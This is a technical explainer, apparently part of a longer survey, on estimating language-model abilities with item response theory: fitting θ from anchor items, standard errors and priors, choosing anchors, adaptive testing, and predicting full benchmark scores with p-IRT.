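The example starts from θ = 0, where the expected number of successes is 2.5 and the curvature is 0.853. The first step is 0.5 / 0.853, which gives θ = 0.586. The second step gives θ = 0.591, and further steps change only later decimals.

Newton's method can still overshoot from a bad starting point, because the curvature is nearly zero far from the anchors' difficulties. From θ = 4, the first step in the example goes to about −6 and the next to more than 100. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) limit each step to one unit, which brings the example from 4 to 0.59 in five steps. If Newton's method has not converged after 100 steps, they switch to bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval known to contain the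 answer.

L-BFGS is useful when there are many unknowns because it estimates the curvature from how the slope changed over the last few steps, which avoids calculating and storing a large matrix. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of it for calibration, which involves fitting tens of thousands of items. For a new model, which has only a few unknowns, the paper uses a more precise variant of Newton's method that restricts each step to a region where its approximation is reliable. The paper also keeps every probability at least 10⁻¹⁰ away from 0 and 1, since the logarithm of zero is infinite.

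### Fisher information and the standard error

The curvature also determines how precise the estimate is. If the loss rises steeply on both sides of the minimum, only a narrow range of θ is compatible with the answers. An item's contribution to the curvature is its Fisher information:

I(θ) = a²p(1 − p)

It is largest when the model has a 50% chance of answering the item correctly, and it grows with the square of the discrimination. A later section uses it to select anchors.

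The standard error follows in three steps. At the true ability, the sum S = Σa(y − p) has an expected value of zero. An answer y varies around p with variance p(1 − p), so for independent items the variance of S is Σa²p(1 − p), the total information. Close to the true ability, S falls by that same amount for each unit of θ, so the estimate misses the true value by about S divided by the total information. The variance of this error is the information divided by its own square, and therefore

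standard error = 1 / √(Σa²p(1 − p))

For the five anchors at θ = 0.59, the calculation is as follows.

| Difficulty | Chance of success | Information |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.93 | 0.065 |
| −1 | 0.83 | 0.141 |
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.229 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.240 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.158 |
| Total | 3.00 | 0.833 |

The standard error is 1 / √0.833, or 1.10. A 95% interval for θ extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from −1.56 to 2.74. On an item of difficulty 1.5, the predicted chance of success is 29%, but with only five answers, the 95% interval for that chance runs from 4% to 78%.

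If the model succeeds on 30 of 50 anchors, with ten at each of the five difficulties, the estimate is still 0.59 but the standard error falls to 0.35. The range for the item of difficulty 1.5 narrows to 17% to 44%. These figures treat the anchors' parameters as exact, so they leave out calibration error.

Uncertainty about θ also affects the best single prediction. Averaging the chance of success over a bell curve centred on 0.59 with a standard deviation of 1.10 gives about 32% instead of 29%. The average is closer to 50% because the curve relating ability to success flattens at both ends. With 50 anchors the difference is negligible.

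### Perfect scores and priors

If the new model solves all five anchors, the condition for the minimum becomes Σ(1 − p) = 0. No finite θ satisfies it, because the chance of failure, 1 − p, never reaches zero. The loss keeps falling as θ rises, from 1.20 at θ = 2 to 0.08 at θ = 5 and 0.0005 at θ = 10, so the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite. If the model solves none of the anchors, the estimate is minus infinity.

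Nearly perfect scores give finite but unstable ability estimates. Spagliardi and colleagues fitted a two-parameter model to safety benchmarks, scoring a safe response as 1. On the 1,000 prompts of Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 language models gave safe responses more than 95% of the time, but their ability estimates, θ, ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues present this spread as finer resolution among the safest models, which is partly right, since a model with 43 unsafe responses differs from one with a single unsafe response. Near a perfect score, however, θ depends on individual answers. On 1,000 Rasch items of equal difficulty, going from one failure to two would lower the maximum likelihood estimate by 0.7.

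The usual remedy is a prior, a distribution that describes which abilities were plausible before the test. A standard normal prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, adds θ²/2 to the loss. The ability that minimises this new loss is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. With five of five correct, the condition becomes Σ(1 − p) = θ, which gives θ = 1.38. The prior also adds 1 to the information, so the standard error is 1 / √1.74, or 0.76.

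The estimate of 1.38 depends heavily on the prior. If the prior's standard deviation were 2 instead of 1, the same five answers would give θ = 2.57, and the predicted chance of a correct answer to an item of difficulty 1.5 would rise from 47% to 74%. The answers show only that the model's ability is high compared with the anchors.

Priors also change ordinary estimates. With three of five anchors correct, the standard normal prior lowers the estimate of θ from 0.59 to 0.27. With 30 of 50 correct, it lowers the estimate only to 0.53, because the anchors provide ten times as much information and the prior provides no more than before. Krumdick and colleagues take the mean and spread of the prior from the reference models' abilities. This is reasonable for a model similar to the reference models, but it pulls the estimate for an exceptionally strong model down towards theirs. A later section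 discusses what perfect scores mean for such models.

In machine-learning software, the same addition to the loss is called a ridge penalty. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), which uses item response theory to calibrate the judgments of language models, shows that cross-entropy plus a ridge penalty is the negative logarithm of the posterior probability, apart from a constant factor. That factor matters when the loss is an average over anchors instead of a sum. A penalty of 0.1θ² on the average loss acts as a standard normal prior when there are 5 anchors, but with 500 anchors the prior's standard deviation shrinks to 0.1. If the evaluator keeps the penalty fixed, adding anchors therefore doesn't reduce the prior's influence on the estimate.

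Another option is to keep the whole distribution of plausible abilities instead of only its peak. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) does this for AI agents on software tasks. It lists closely spaced values of θ, multiplies the prior probability of each by the likelihood of the observed results, and rescales the products to add up to 1. It then converts every θ into a benchmark score and reports the average. For the perfect score on five anchors with a standard normal prior, the average θ is 1.41, close to the peak at 1.38. The advantage is that the predictions include the uncertainty about θ.

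### Abilities with several dimensions

When θ is a list of numbers, the loss has the same form. The condition at the minimum must hold separately for each dimension, with that dimension's discriminations as weights. The anchors must also distinguish between the dimensions.

Suppose there are two abilities and every anchor has discriminations (1.2, 0.2) and d = −0.5. The answers then determine only the sum 1.2θ₁ + 0.2θ₂. If that sum is 1.2, the abilities (1, 0), (0.5, 3) and (1.5, −3) all fit equally well. On an item with discriminations (0.2, 1.2) and the same d, they predict success rates of 43%, 96% and 2%. More anchors of the same kind would not help. The loss is at its minimum along a whole line of abilities, and the point on that line where the algorithm stops depends on where it started.

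Having as many different anchors as dimensions prevents the trough but not infinite estimates. With five dimensions and five anchors whose discriminations are linearly independent, every pattern of right and wrong answers has a direction in the ability space along which the loss falls towards zero as θ goes to infinity. With ten anchors, the same happens for exactly half of the 1,024 possible patterns, as long as the discriminations of any five anchors are linearly independent. In one dimension with positive discriminations, it happens only when all the answers are right or all are wrong.

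This may help explain a poor result in a test of audio models. Gan, Held and Yang (2026), in *Putting HUMANS first*, predicted models' scores on 40 audio tasks from subsets of the items. They estimated five-dimensional abilities by maximum likelihood, without a prior, starting the search from zero. With 10 anchors, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.49, compared with 0.56 for the plain average of 10 random items. Both methods reached about 0.86 with 50 items and 0.96 with 200. Gan and colleagues suspect overfitting to the small number of source models. Each calibration had only 12 models, so the item parameters were probably poor as well. The experiment cannot separate the effect of poor item parameters from the difficulty of estimating five abilities from 10 answers.

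A prior makes the estimate finite and unique, and it can let evidence about one ability inform the estimate of another. Krumdick and colleagues use a normal prior with the reference models' covariances, which measure how their abilities vary together. Suppose two abilities have a correlation of 0.8 among the reference models, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the anchors show that a new model's first ability is exactly 1 but give no information about the second, the estimate of the second is 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.6. This lets Krumdick and colleagues estimate several abilities from as few as 16 items, but the estimates for a model with an unusual profile will be too close to the typical pattern until there are anchors for both its weaker and stronger abilities.

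### Repeated attempts and partial credit

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so evaluators often ask it several times. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* records solve rates over up to 32 attempts per item. If a model succeeds in k of n attempts, the item contributes −[k log p + (n − k) log(1 − p)] to the loss. This is n times the ordinary formula with y = k/n.

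If the new model tried each of the five anchors ten times and succeeded 30 times in total, its estimated ability would still be 0.59. The formula would give a standard error of 0.35, the same as for 50 different anchors, which is too small. Repeating the items gives a more accurate solve rate on those five, but doesn't show whether the model is unusually good or bad at them for reasons unrelated to θ. If the model always gives the same answer to an item, the last nine attempts add no information, and the standard error is still 1.10.

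Partial credit also produces fractions, for example when a program passes 60% of its tests. Evaluators can enter the fraction into the cross-entropy as y = 0.6. The loss is then no longer the logarithm of a probability, because the statistical model describes only right and wrong answers. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* explains that the estimate still works because the condition Σa(y − p) = 0 requires only that the average of y at a given ability equals p, whatever the distribution of y.

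The standard error does depend on that distribution. Fractions usually vary less than right-or-wrong answers with the same average, so the ordinary formula overstates the error. A "sandwich" estimate replaces the assumed variation with the observed one:

standard error = √(Σa²(y − p)²) / Σa²p(1 − p)

If the five anchors had fractional scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, the total would be 3 and θ would again be 0.59. The sandwich formula gives a standard error of 0.09 instead of 1.10. Five items are too few to make 0.09 reliable, but scores this close to the predicted curve are much stronger evidence about θ than three successes and two failures.

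Many evaluators convert partial credit to right or wrong first. Gan and colleagues chose a threshold that kept the overall average score roughly unchanged, while Spagliardi and colleagues counted a response as safe only if it received the highest safety rating. Both conversions discard information. If the threshold is 0.5, a program that passes 51% of its tests counts the same as one that passes them all.

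*CalibratedRubric* (2026), a method for grading open-ended answers, keeps the separate score levels by using a graded response model, which gives each level its own difficulty. Suppose a task awards 0, 1 or 2 points, the difficulty is 0 for scoring at least one point and 2 for scoring both, and a = 1. A model with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of at least one point and a 27% chance of two, so its chances of exactly 0, 1 and 2 points are 27%, 46% and 27%. The loss uses the logarithm of the probability assigned to the model's actual score.

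### Benchmarks with unequal weights

An unweighted sum has one term per anchor, so a benchmark with many anchors influences the estimate more than one with few. An evaluator can change this by multiplying each term by a weight w, and the condition at the minimum becomes Σwa(y − p) = 0.

Suppose a new model solves 60% of 80 anchors from benchmark A and 30% of 20 anchors from benchmark B, all Rasch items of difficulty 0. It has solved 54 of 100 anchors, so its unweighted θ estimate is 0.16. If the two benchmarks receive equal total weight, the weighted solve rate is 45% and the estimate is −0.20. If a single ability governed both benchmarks, the two estimates would differ only by chance, so a difference larger than chance would explain suggests that one number does not describe the model well.

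Weighting benchmarks equally makes the estimate less precise. When the chances of success are near 50%, the standard error in this example rises from 0.20 to 0.25, as if there were only 64 anchors. The formula for the standard error also changes, to √(Σw²a²p(1 − p)) / Σwa²p(1 − p). Multiplying every weight by ten correctly leaves this result unchanged, whereas treating the weighted curvature as information would wrongly shrink the standard error to about a third of its size.

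Weights can also reflect how noisy the data are. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, 22 language models link HELM and the Open LLM Leaderboard. For these models, the leaderboard's option probabilities gave smaller standard errors than HELM's right-or-wrong answers, and weighting both equally gave larger errors than using the probabilities alone. Better weights would have given HELM's noisier answers less influence.

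The weights used to estimate θ can differ from those used to report a score. Gan and colleagues give every anchor the same weight in the loss, then average the predicted results so that each of the 40 tasks counts equally.

### Correlated items

The standard error formula assumes local independence. When a model misreads a passage and fails all five questions about it, the errors y − p have the same sign and do not cancel. The sum Σa(y − p) then varies more than it would under independence, so the calculated standard error is too small.

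If anchors of equal information come in groups of m, and the errors within a group have a correlation of ρ, the true variance of the ability estimate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times the variance calculated by treating the anchors as independent. For example, with 50 anchors near the model's ability, five for each of ten passages, and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 2.2. The standard error is then 0.42 instead of 0.28, and the 50 anchors give as much information as about 23 independent ones.

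A weak correlation among all the anchors is harder to notice and limits precision. With ρ = 0.01 between every pair, 50 anchors give as much information as 34 independent ones, and 500 give as much as 83. Adding more anchors can never give more information than 100 independent ones would. In the simulations from *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, uncertainty about ability kept falling with the square root of the number of items, from 25 up to 1,000. Those items were simulated as independent, so real benchmarks can be expected to give less precise estimates.

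When the groups are known, a version of the sandwich formula corrects for them by summing a(y − p) within each passage before squaring. This requires a reasonable number of groups and doesn't account for correlations between them. Unlabelled groups, such as questions that rely on the same obscure fact, have to be found by checking which pairs of items still have correlated answers across the reference models after accounting for θ. *CalibratedRubric* leaves the standard version of this check, Yen's Q₃, to future work.

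### What the estimate means when the response model is wrong

No item response model describes AI models exactly. With a single θ, for example, a model that is weaker overall can't be more likely than a stronger one to solve any item. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* allows for this by placing models and items on a two-dimensional map and lowering the log-odds of success by the distance between them. If two items are equally difficult overall but one is 1.5 units closer to a model on the map, the model's odds of solving the closer item are about 4.5 times as high.

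Minimising cross-entropy still produces an estimate in such cases. With many anchors, the estimate approaches the θ whose predicted chances of success are closest, on average across the anchors, to the model's true success rates. The errors at that θ cancel out across the anchor set but can be large on individual items or subjects.

In the Rasch model, this cancellation makes the predicted average on the anchors match the observed average, and the prediction carries over to a larger benchmark if the anchors are a representative sample of it. In the two-parameter model, only the average weighted by discrimination is sure to match, so the plain average can still be wrong. Spagliardi and colleagues compared the plain average with θ on random subsets of safety benchmarks, measuring each one's rank correlation with the plain average on the full benchmark. On 78 items from WMDP, a test of hazardous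 biology knowledge, the correlation was 0.86 for the plain average and 0.80 for θ. On 260 items from Anthropic Red Team, the figures were 0.96 and 0.91, and on AIR-Bench 2024 the two methods were practically equal. Estimating θ did not improve the ranking when the items were a random sample, although the plain average had the advantage of being the same kind of score as the target.

The choice of anchors matters more when their mix of subjects differs from that of the tasks to be predicted. Suppose a new model solves 80% of mathematics items and 40% of programming items, all with a fitted Rasch difficulty of 0. If half the anchors come from each subject, the model's average score is 60% and θ is 0.41. If 80% of the anchors are mathematics items, θ is 0.94, and if 80% are programming items, it is −0.08. Each θ minimises cross-entropy on its own anchor set, but the predicted scores on a programming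 benchmark are 60%, 72% and 48%, when the true score is 40%. With 1,000 anchors, half from each subject, the calculated 95% range for the programming score would narrow to between 57% and 63%, which excludes the true score.

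## Choosing the anchor items

The anchors must estimate the new model's ability, θ, precisely (the second of the five assumptions) and represent all the items the model does not attempt. The items that measure ability best often represent the rest poorly.

### Representative and informative anchors

Suppose a benchmark has 100 Rasch items at three levels of difficulty, and the evaluator can run only ten of them as anchors. The evaluator could choose a representative set, which has the same proportion of items at each level as the benchmark, or an informative set, which consists of the items with the most Fisher information. For a model with θ = 0, the most informative items are those of difficulty 0.

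| Difficulty | Items in benchmark | Chance of success at θ = 0 | Information per item | Representative set | Informative set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 50 | 88% | 0.105 | 5 | 0 |
| 0 | 30 | 50% | 0.250 | 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 12% | 0.105 | 2 | 0 |

The informative set gives a standard error of 0.63 for θ, against 0.82 for the representative set. This corresponds to an error of about 9 percentage points in the predicted benchmark score, instead of 12. However, the model will solve about 50% of the informative anchors and 61% of the benchmark, so its plain average on those anchors is a biased estimate of its benchmark score. The item parameters are needed to predict the 61% from the 50%.

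Now suppose the hard items are all programming tasks, and the new model is unusually good at programming and solves half of them. Its true benchmark score is 69%. The informative set contains no programming tasks, so it still gives a prediction of 61%, and more anchors of the same kind would not change that. The representative set includes two programming tasks and gives 69% on average, although any single test with ten anchors will be noisy.

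High discrimination adds information only near the item's difficulty. At ability θ = 0, an item with discrimination a = 2 has information 1 if its difficulty b is 0, but only 0.07 if b = 2. An item with a = 1 and b = 2 has more information there, 0.105.

### Clustering items by the reference models' answers

Clustering is meant to select representative anchor items. In the small response matrix at the start, reference models A and B solved items 2 and 4, while C failed both. If the new model also solves both or fails both, one of the two items is redundant.

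To choose their anchor points, Vivek and colleagues (2023) measured the redundancy between each pair of items by correlating the reference models' confidence in the right answers. They then used an algorithm to choose anchors so that every other item correlated as strongly as possible with its nearest anchor. They weighted each anchor by the share of the benchmark's items in its cluster, the group of items represented by that anchor, and scored a new model by the weighted average of its confidence in the right answers to the anchors.

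In one example, three anchors represented a sentiment test of 872 items, with weights of 0.47, 0.48 and 0.05. A model with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 on them would score 0.77. These three anchors identified the better of two randomly chosen models 84% of the time, compared with 67% for three random items. Right-or-wrong scoring would have been very coarse with so few anchors, since one wrong answer could lower the score by 48 points.

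Across six language tasks, with ten reference models and 1 to 30 anchors, the weighted anchors had an average rank correlation of 0.61 with the full benchmark, compared with 0.53 for accuracy on random items. The advantage shrank as the sets grew. In 19 of 30 settings, random selection matched the anchors before reaching 100 items, and in five of those it did better. One reason is that average confidence does not rank models exactly as accuracy does, even over a whole benchmark.

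The method failed badly on text-curie-001, an older OpenAI model, when the task was to decide whether two Quora questions had the same meaning. Vivek and colleagues used clusters from 60 reference models to predict the model's individual answers, but only 54% of the predictions matched, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For two other models on the same task, 89% and 76% matched. The reference models tended to succeed or fail on a whole cluster together, whereas text-curie-001's successes were scattered across the clusters, so its answer to an anchor was little help in predicting its other answers in that cluster.

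Clusters can also be accidental. With three reference models, there are only eight possible columns of right-or-wrong answers, so many unrelated items will look identical. In a small experiment on MMLU with seven reference models, Vivek and colleagues found that weighted anchors did worse than random items on the Global Facts subject (0.15 against 0.25). They suspect that the correlations between such miscellaneous questions were weak or spurious.

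### Clustering items by their fitted parameters

Maia Polo and colleagues adapted the method to right-or-wrong answers by describing each item by its column in the response matrix, which can have hundreds of entries. They then tried a shorter description, the item's fitted discriminations and difficulty, which came to at most 16 numbers. The remaining steps are the same for both descriptions:

1. Choose the number of anchors, K, and divide the items into K clusters of similar items.
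2. Take the item closest to the centre of each cluster as its anchor.
3. Weight each anchor by its cluster's share of the benchmark.

Fitted parameters smooth out some of the chance variation in individual answers. Two items of the same difficulty that require the same abilities get similar parameters, even if a few reference models happened to solve one and fail the other.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested both versions on 40 models specialised in fields such as programming, biology and finance, whose strengths differ from those of ordinary models. On MMLU, clustering by answers became clearly less accurate, while clustering by parameters was only slightly affected. This supports clustering by parameters, though the clusters can be no better than the calibration. They also depend on the parameters' units. If difficulties range from −4 to 4 and discriminations from 0.5 to 2, the distances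 between items reflect mostly difficulty unless the evaluator rescales the parameters first.

### Spreading informative items over the ability range

It is hard to choose a fixed set of informative items because an item's information depends on θ, and the new model's θ is not yet known. One solution is to sum each item's information over the reference models and keep the items with the highest totals. Spagliardi and colleagues describe this rule and a refinement that builds the set one item at a time, always adding the item that most reduces the sum of the reference models' standard errors. If most reference models have abilities near 0, the simple total keeps favouring items near 0, while the refinement starts to favour other items once those models are well measured.

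Spreading out the anchors' difficulties can make ability estimates less precise in the middle of the scale but more even across models. For example, if 30 anchors with a = 2 all have a difficulty of 0, the standard error is 0.18 for a model with θ = 0 and 0.43 for one with θ = 1.5. With ten of those anchors at each of −1.5, 0 and 1.5 instead, the standard errors are 0.27 and 0.29.

Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024), in *metabench*, applied this principle to the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, using results from more than 5,000 language models. They started with 28,632 items and reduced them in stages:

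1. Remove items that more than 95% of the models solved, items whose results hardly varied, and items whose results hardly correlated with the total score.
2. Draw 10,000 random subsets of 350 items from each benchmark and keep the subset that best predicted the full score.
3. Fit item response models to those 350 items and calculate each item's information at every ability.
4. Divide the ability range into sections that each contain the same number of models. In each section, pick the most informative item, provided it exceeds a threshold.

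A search set the number of sections and the threshold by balancing prediction error against the number of items. The procedure left 739 items in total, with counts per benchmark ranging from 58 for HellaSwag to 237 for GSM8K. A regression curve then converted the ability estimated from each benchmark's selected items into a predicted score.

The root-mean-square error averaged 1.9 percentage points. Kipnis and colleagues compared each selected set with 10,000 random subsets of the same size. The selected items beat at least 94% of the random subsets on five benchmarks, but only 55% on TruthfulQA. When they predicted each score from the abilities on all six benchmarks, the average error fell to 1.5 points and the selected items beat nearly all the random subsets. Metabench had an advantage in that comparison, because its prediction for the science benchmark ARC drew on all 739 items, while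 each random subset had only 100 items, all from ARC. The final version of *metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) reports an average error of 1.24 points per benchmark and 0.58 for the total score, still with less than 3% of the items.

Li and colleagues got less favourable results when they compared abilities estimated from a subset with abilities estimated from the whole benchmark. On HellaSwag, metabench's two published subsets had average errors of 0.51 and 1.57 units of θ, while 100 random items had an error of 0.24. The subsets greatly underestimated the models' abilities, which Li and colleagues attribute to poor coverage of the benchmark. On TruthfulQA, both subsets did better than random items.

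### Adaptive testing

Adaptive testing chooses the anchors while the new model is answering. It is common in educational exams and works in a loop:

1. Start with a provisional θ, usually the average of the reference models.
2. Give the model the unused item with the most information at that θ.
3. Estimate θ again from all the answers so far.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the test reaches a set length or the standard error falls below a set limit.

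Suppose the item bank has a Rasch item at every difficulty and the evaluator uses a standard normal prior. The model solves the first item, which has b = 0. This raises the MAP estimate of its ability to 0.40, so the next item has b = 0.40. A second success raises the estimate to 0.74. The model then fails an item with b = 0.74, and the estimate falls to 0.45, so the fourth item has b = 0.45. As the estimate settles, the model has about an even chance of solving each new item, which is when a Rasch item is most informative. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) notes that choosing items this way avoids those on which the model would almost certainly score high or low.

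Li and colleagues' program picks each item at random from the five most informative ones, so that it does not rely too heavily on one kind of question. Each model answers between 30 and 500 items, and the test stops within that range once the standard error reaches 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. On average, a model needed between 30 and 89 items per benchmark.

A stopping rule based on the standard error ends the test too early if that error is underestimated. On HellaSwag, reaching the strictest limit of 0.1 took 41 items on average. A true standard error of 0.1 would give a mean absolute error of about 0.08, but the actual difference from the full-benchmark ability averaged 0.157. Reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes a total information of 100, or about 2.4 per item, which requires discriminations above 3 even when every item's difficulty exactly matches the model's ability. The program favours items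 with the highest estimated discrimination, and some of those estimates are probably too high. Habba and colleagues also found larger prediction errors when they picked anchors by discrimination instead of by clustering.

### Testing adaptive selection during training

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues tested adaptive selection on models still being trained. Such models are hard to measure with a fixed anchor set, because each one starts close to guessing and ends up solving most of the easier items.

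They calibrated a two-parameter model separately for each of the six leaderboard benchmarks. The 102 reference models included no fine-tuned or merged models, which would have formed clusters of near-copies, and no relatives of the models to be tested. The test covered six language models with 2.8 to 65 billion parameters, each at 61 to 94 stages of training.

Hofmann and colleagues measured error, variance and saturation. For error, they ranked each model by its result on one benchmark and calculated the distance from its rank by accuracy on another benchmark of the same capability, such as MMLU for ARC. Variance is the total up-and-down movement of the score during training, divided by the net change, so a steadily rising curve gets about 1. For saturation, they calculated the rank correlation between the stage of training and the score. A value near 1 means the benchmark still registers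 progress.

The table compares adaptive selection with two simpler methods, accuracy on random items and θ estimated from random items.

| Measure and method | 10 items | 50 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance: random, accuracy | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| Rank distance: random, θ | 14.1 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| Rank distance: adaptive, θ | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
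| Variance: random, accuracy | 29.0 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| Variance: random, θ | 18.2 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| Variance: adaptive, θ | 10.7 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| Saturation: random, accuracy | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Saturation: random, θ | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Saturation: adaptive, θ | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Adaptive selection is best in every column, but small differences in rank distance mean little, since the figure for random accuracy gets worse between 50 and 100 items.

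Hofmann and colleagues compared adaptive selection with earlier fixed anchor sets of the same size. With ten items, the rank distance was 20.0 for Vivek and colleagues' anchor points and 10.1 for adaptive selection. With 100 items, it was 9.8 for the set by Maia Polo and colleagues and 8.7 for adaptive selection. With metabench's item counts, which averaged 143 per benchmark, it was 8.7 for metabench and 8.6 for adaptive selection. A fixed set that covers the ability range was therefore about as good for predicting rank. The fixed sets were much worse on variance, where the set by Maia Polo and colleagues scored 30.5, compared with 19.8 for accuracy on random items and 6.1 for adaptive selection.

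Adaptive selection also avoided most mislabelled questions. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, while an adaptive set contained 0.01. When the official answer to a question is wrong, strong models do no better on it than weak ones, so its estimated discrimination is low and the program rarely picks it.

Favouring discriminating items can hide real weaknesses. Amber, one of the six test models, became less truthful during training, and its TruthfulQA score fell. But when Hofmann and colleagues used a single ability for all six benchmarks, Amber's estimated ability rose, because the fit gave more weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend. They went back to using a separate ability for each benchmark.

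### What adaptive testing gives up

Two models that take an adaptive test answer mostly different items. In the tests by Li and colleagues, two models shared only 11% to 23% of their items. The test also gives each model items it has a roughly even chance of answering correctly, so the raw scores are similar by design. Suppose a weak model solves half of a set with an average difficulty of −1 and a strong model solves half of a set with an average difficulty of 1. The two-unit gap between them comes entirely from the item parameters. If calibration overestimated the difficulty of the hard items by 0.3, the strong model's lead is overstated by 0.3. With a fixed anchor set, both models would have answered the same items, and the error would hardly have affected their order.

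*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, adds that adaptive subsets may no longer represent the full benchmark. It also notes that others can reproduce a result only with a complete log of the items each model received. Adaptive tests also take longer, because the choice of each item depends on the previous answer. An evaluator can run 50 one-hour software tasks in parallel in about an hour, but running them one at a time in an adaptive test would take 50 hours.

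### How many anchors are enough

The formula for the standard error also gives the number of anchors needed for a chosen precision. With Rasch anchors exactly at the model's level, a standard error of 0.3 takes 44 anchors, 0.2 takes 100 and 0.1 takes 400. If every anchor had a = 2, a quarter as many would be enough.

Few anchors match a model's level closely. If the difficulties are spread evenly between −3 and 3, a model with θ = 0 needs 166 random Rasch anchors for a standard error of 0.2. A model with θ = 3 needs 302, because most of the anchors are too easy to be informative. Adaptive selection can bring both numbers down towards 100 if the bank has enough items near each model's level.

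How precisely θ must be estimated depends on how the estimate will be used. On a benchmark with that even spread, a standard error of 0.2 in θ changes the predicted score by about 3.0 points at θ = 0 but only 1.7 points at θ = 3, where the model solves most of the items. Ranking similar models takes more precision. Hofmann and colleagues tried ending the test once the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. For one model tested on HellaSwag, this took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through.

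Measuring several abilities takes even more anchors. If 100 Rasch anchors at the model's level are split evenly among five unrelated abilities, with each anchor measuring only one, there are 20 per ability. The standard error for each ability is then 0.45, compared with 0.2 when all 100 anchors measure the same ability, and reaching 0.2 for all five takes 500 anchors. When the abilities are correlated, a prior can use results on one to inform estimates of the others, which reduces the number of anchors needed.

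The anchors also have to cover every dimension, since anchors that all have discriminations (1.2, 0.2) cannot separate two abilities. Replacing 10 of 50 such anchors with ones that have discriminations (0.2, 1.2) gives standard errors of 0.29 for the first ability and 0.54 for the second, if the model has a 50% chance of answering each item correctly.

### Whether careful selection matters

With any of these methods, the choice of anchors may matter less than the prediction step that follows. The item parameters already account for each anchor's difficulty, so even a random set can give a usable estimate of θ. Much of the remaining error may come from items that the statistical model describes badly, and more informative anchors do not correct this error.

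Hofmann and colleagues' results partly support this. With 100 random items, replacing accuracy with θ reduced the rank distance from 16.9 to 10.6, and adaptive selection reduced it only a little more, to 8.7. With 500 items, selection made almost no difference. But selection accounted for most of the drop in variance, and with ten items it reduced the rank distance from 14.1 to 10.1.

*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) tested selection by Fisher information on subsets of 50 to 1,000 items. One version treated the item parameters as exact, and the other averaged the information over their uncertainty. Averaging lowers the value of items with uncertain parameters. An item with a = 2 and an estimated difficulty of 0 appears to provide information of 1 at θ = 0, but if its true difficulty is either −1 or 1, it provides only 0.42. Averaging improved the recovered ranking in most comparisons with 100 or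 more items, but neither version reliably beat random selection at any size. The paper attributes this to the reference ranking it used rather than to the selection rule, so it remains unclear whether selection by Fisher information is better than random selection.

Ling and colleagues note that random sampling can remain competitive when new models differ greatly from the reference models, for example after a large jump in performance. Random sampling does not use the reference models' response patterns to choose items, so its choices do not become outdated when those patterns change.

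## Predicting the rest of the same benchmark

To turn an estimate of θ into a predicted benchmark score, we keep the anchor answers, fill each missing answer with its predicted probability, and average over all N items:

predicted score = (Σy over the anchors + Σp over the unseen items) / N

Maia Polo and colleagues introduced this estimate for language models and called it performance-IRT, or p-IRT. In the running example, the new model solved three of five anchors and has θ = 0.59. Suppose the benchmark has five more Rasch items.

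| Difficulty of unseen item | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of success | 89% | 75% | 52% | 29% | 13% |

The five chances add up to 2.58, so the predicted score is (3 + 2.58) / 10, or 56%. This is lower than the 60% average on the anchors because the unseen items are harder, with an average difficulty of 0.5 instead of 0.

The 56% estimate has a wide margin of error because it rests on only five answers. The standard error of θ is 1.10, which contributes about 9 percentage points of uncertainty. Chance variation on the five unseen items contributes another 9, and the two combine to about 13. On a benchmark with thousands of items, the chance variation averages out, leaving only the error in θ and any error in the response model.

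In this small example, half the score comes from observed answers. With 100 anchors from the 14,000 items of MMLU, the observed answers make up only 0.7% of the score and affect the rest only through θ. Maia Polo and colleagues prove that p-IRT approaches the best possible prediction as the number of anchors grows, if the response model is right and the item parameters are exact.

### Mixing in the anchor average

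Adding anchors does not remove the error caused by a wrong response model. For example, suppose every item in a large benchmark has difficulty 0, half with a = 2 and half with a = 0.5. If the new model solves 80% of the steep items (a = 2) and 30% of the others, its true score is 55%. No value of θ fits both figures. The steep items count four times as much in the estimate, which gives θ = 0.51 and a p-IRT prediction of 65%. The prediction stays near 65% however many anchors the model answers, as long as they remain a small part of the benchmark.

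The plain average of randomly chosen anchors has the opposite weakness. It is right on average, but with 100 anchors its standard error is 5 points. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore combine the two in a generalised version, gp-IRT:

gp-IRT = λ × (weighted anchor average) + (1 − λ) × (p-IRT)

λ = B² / (v/n + B²)

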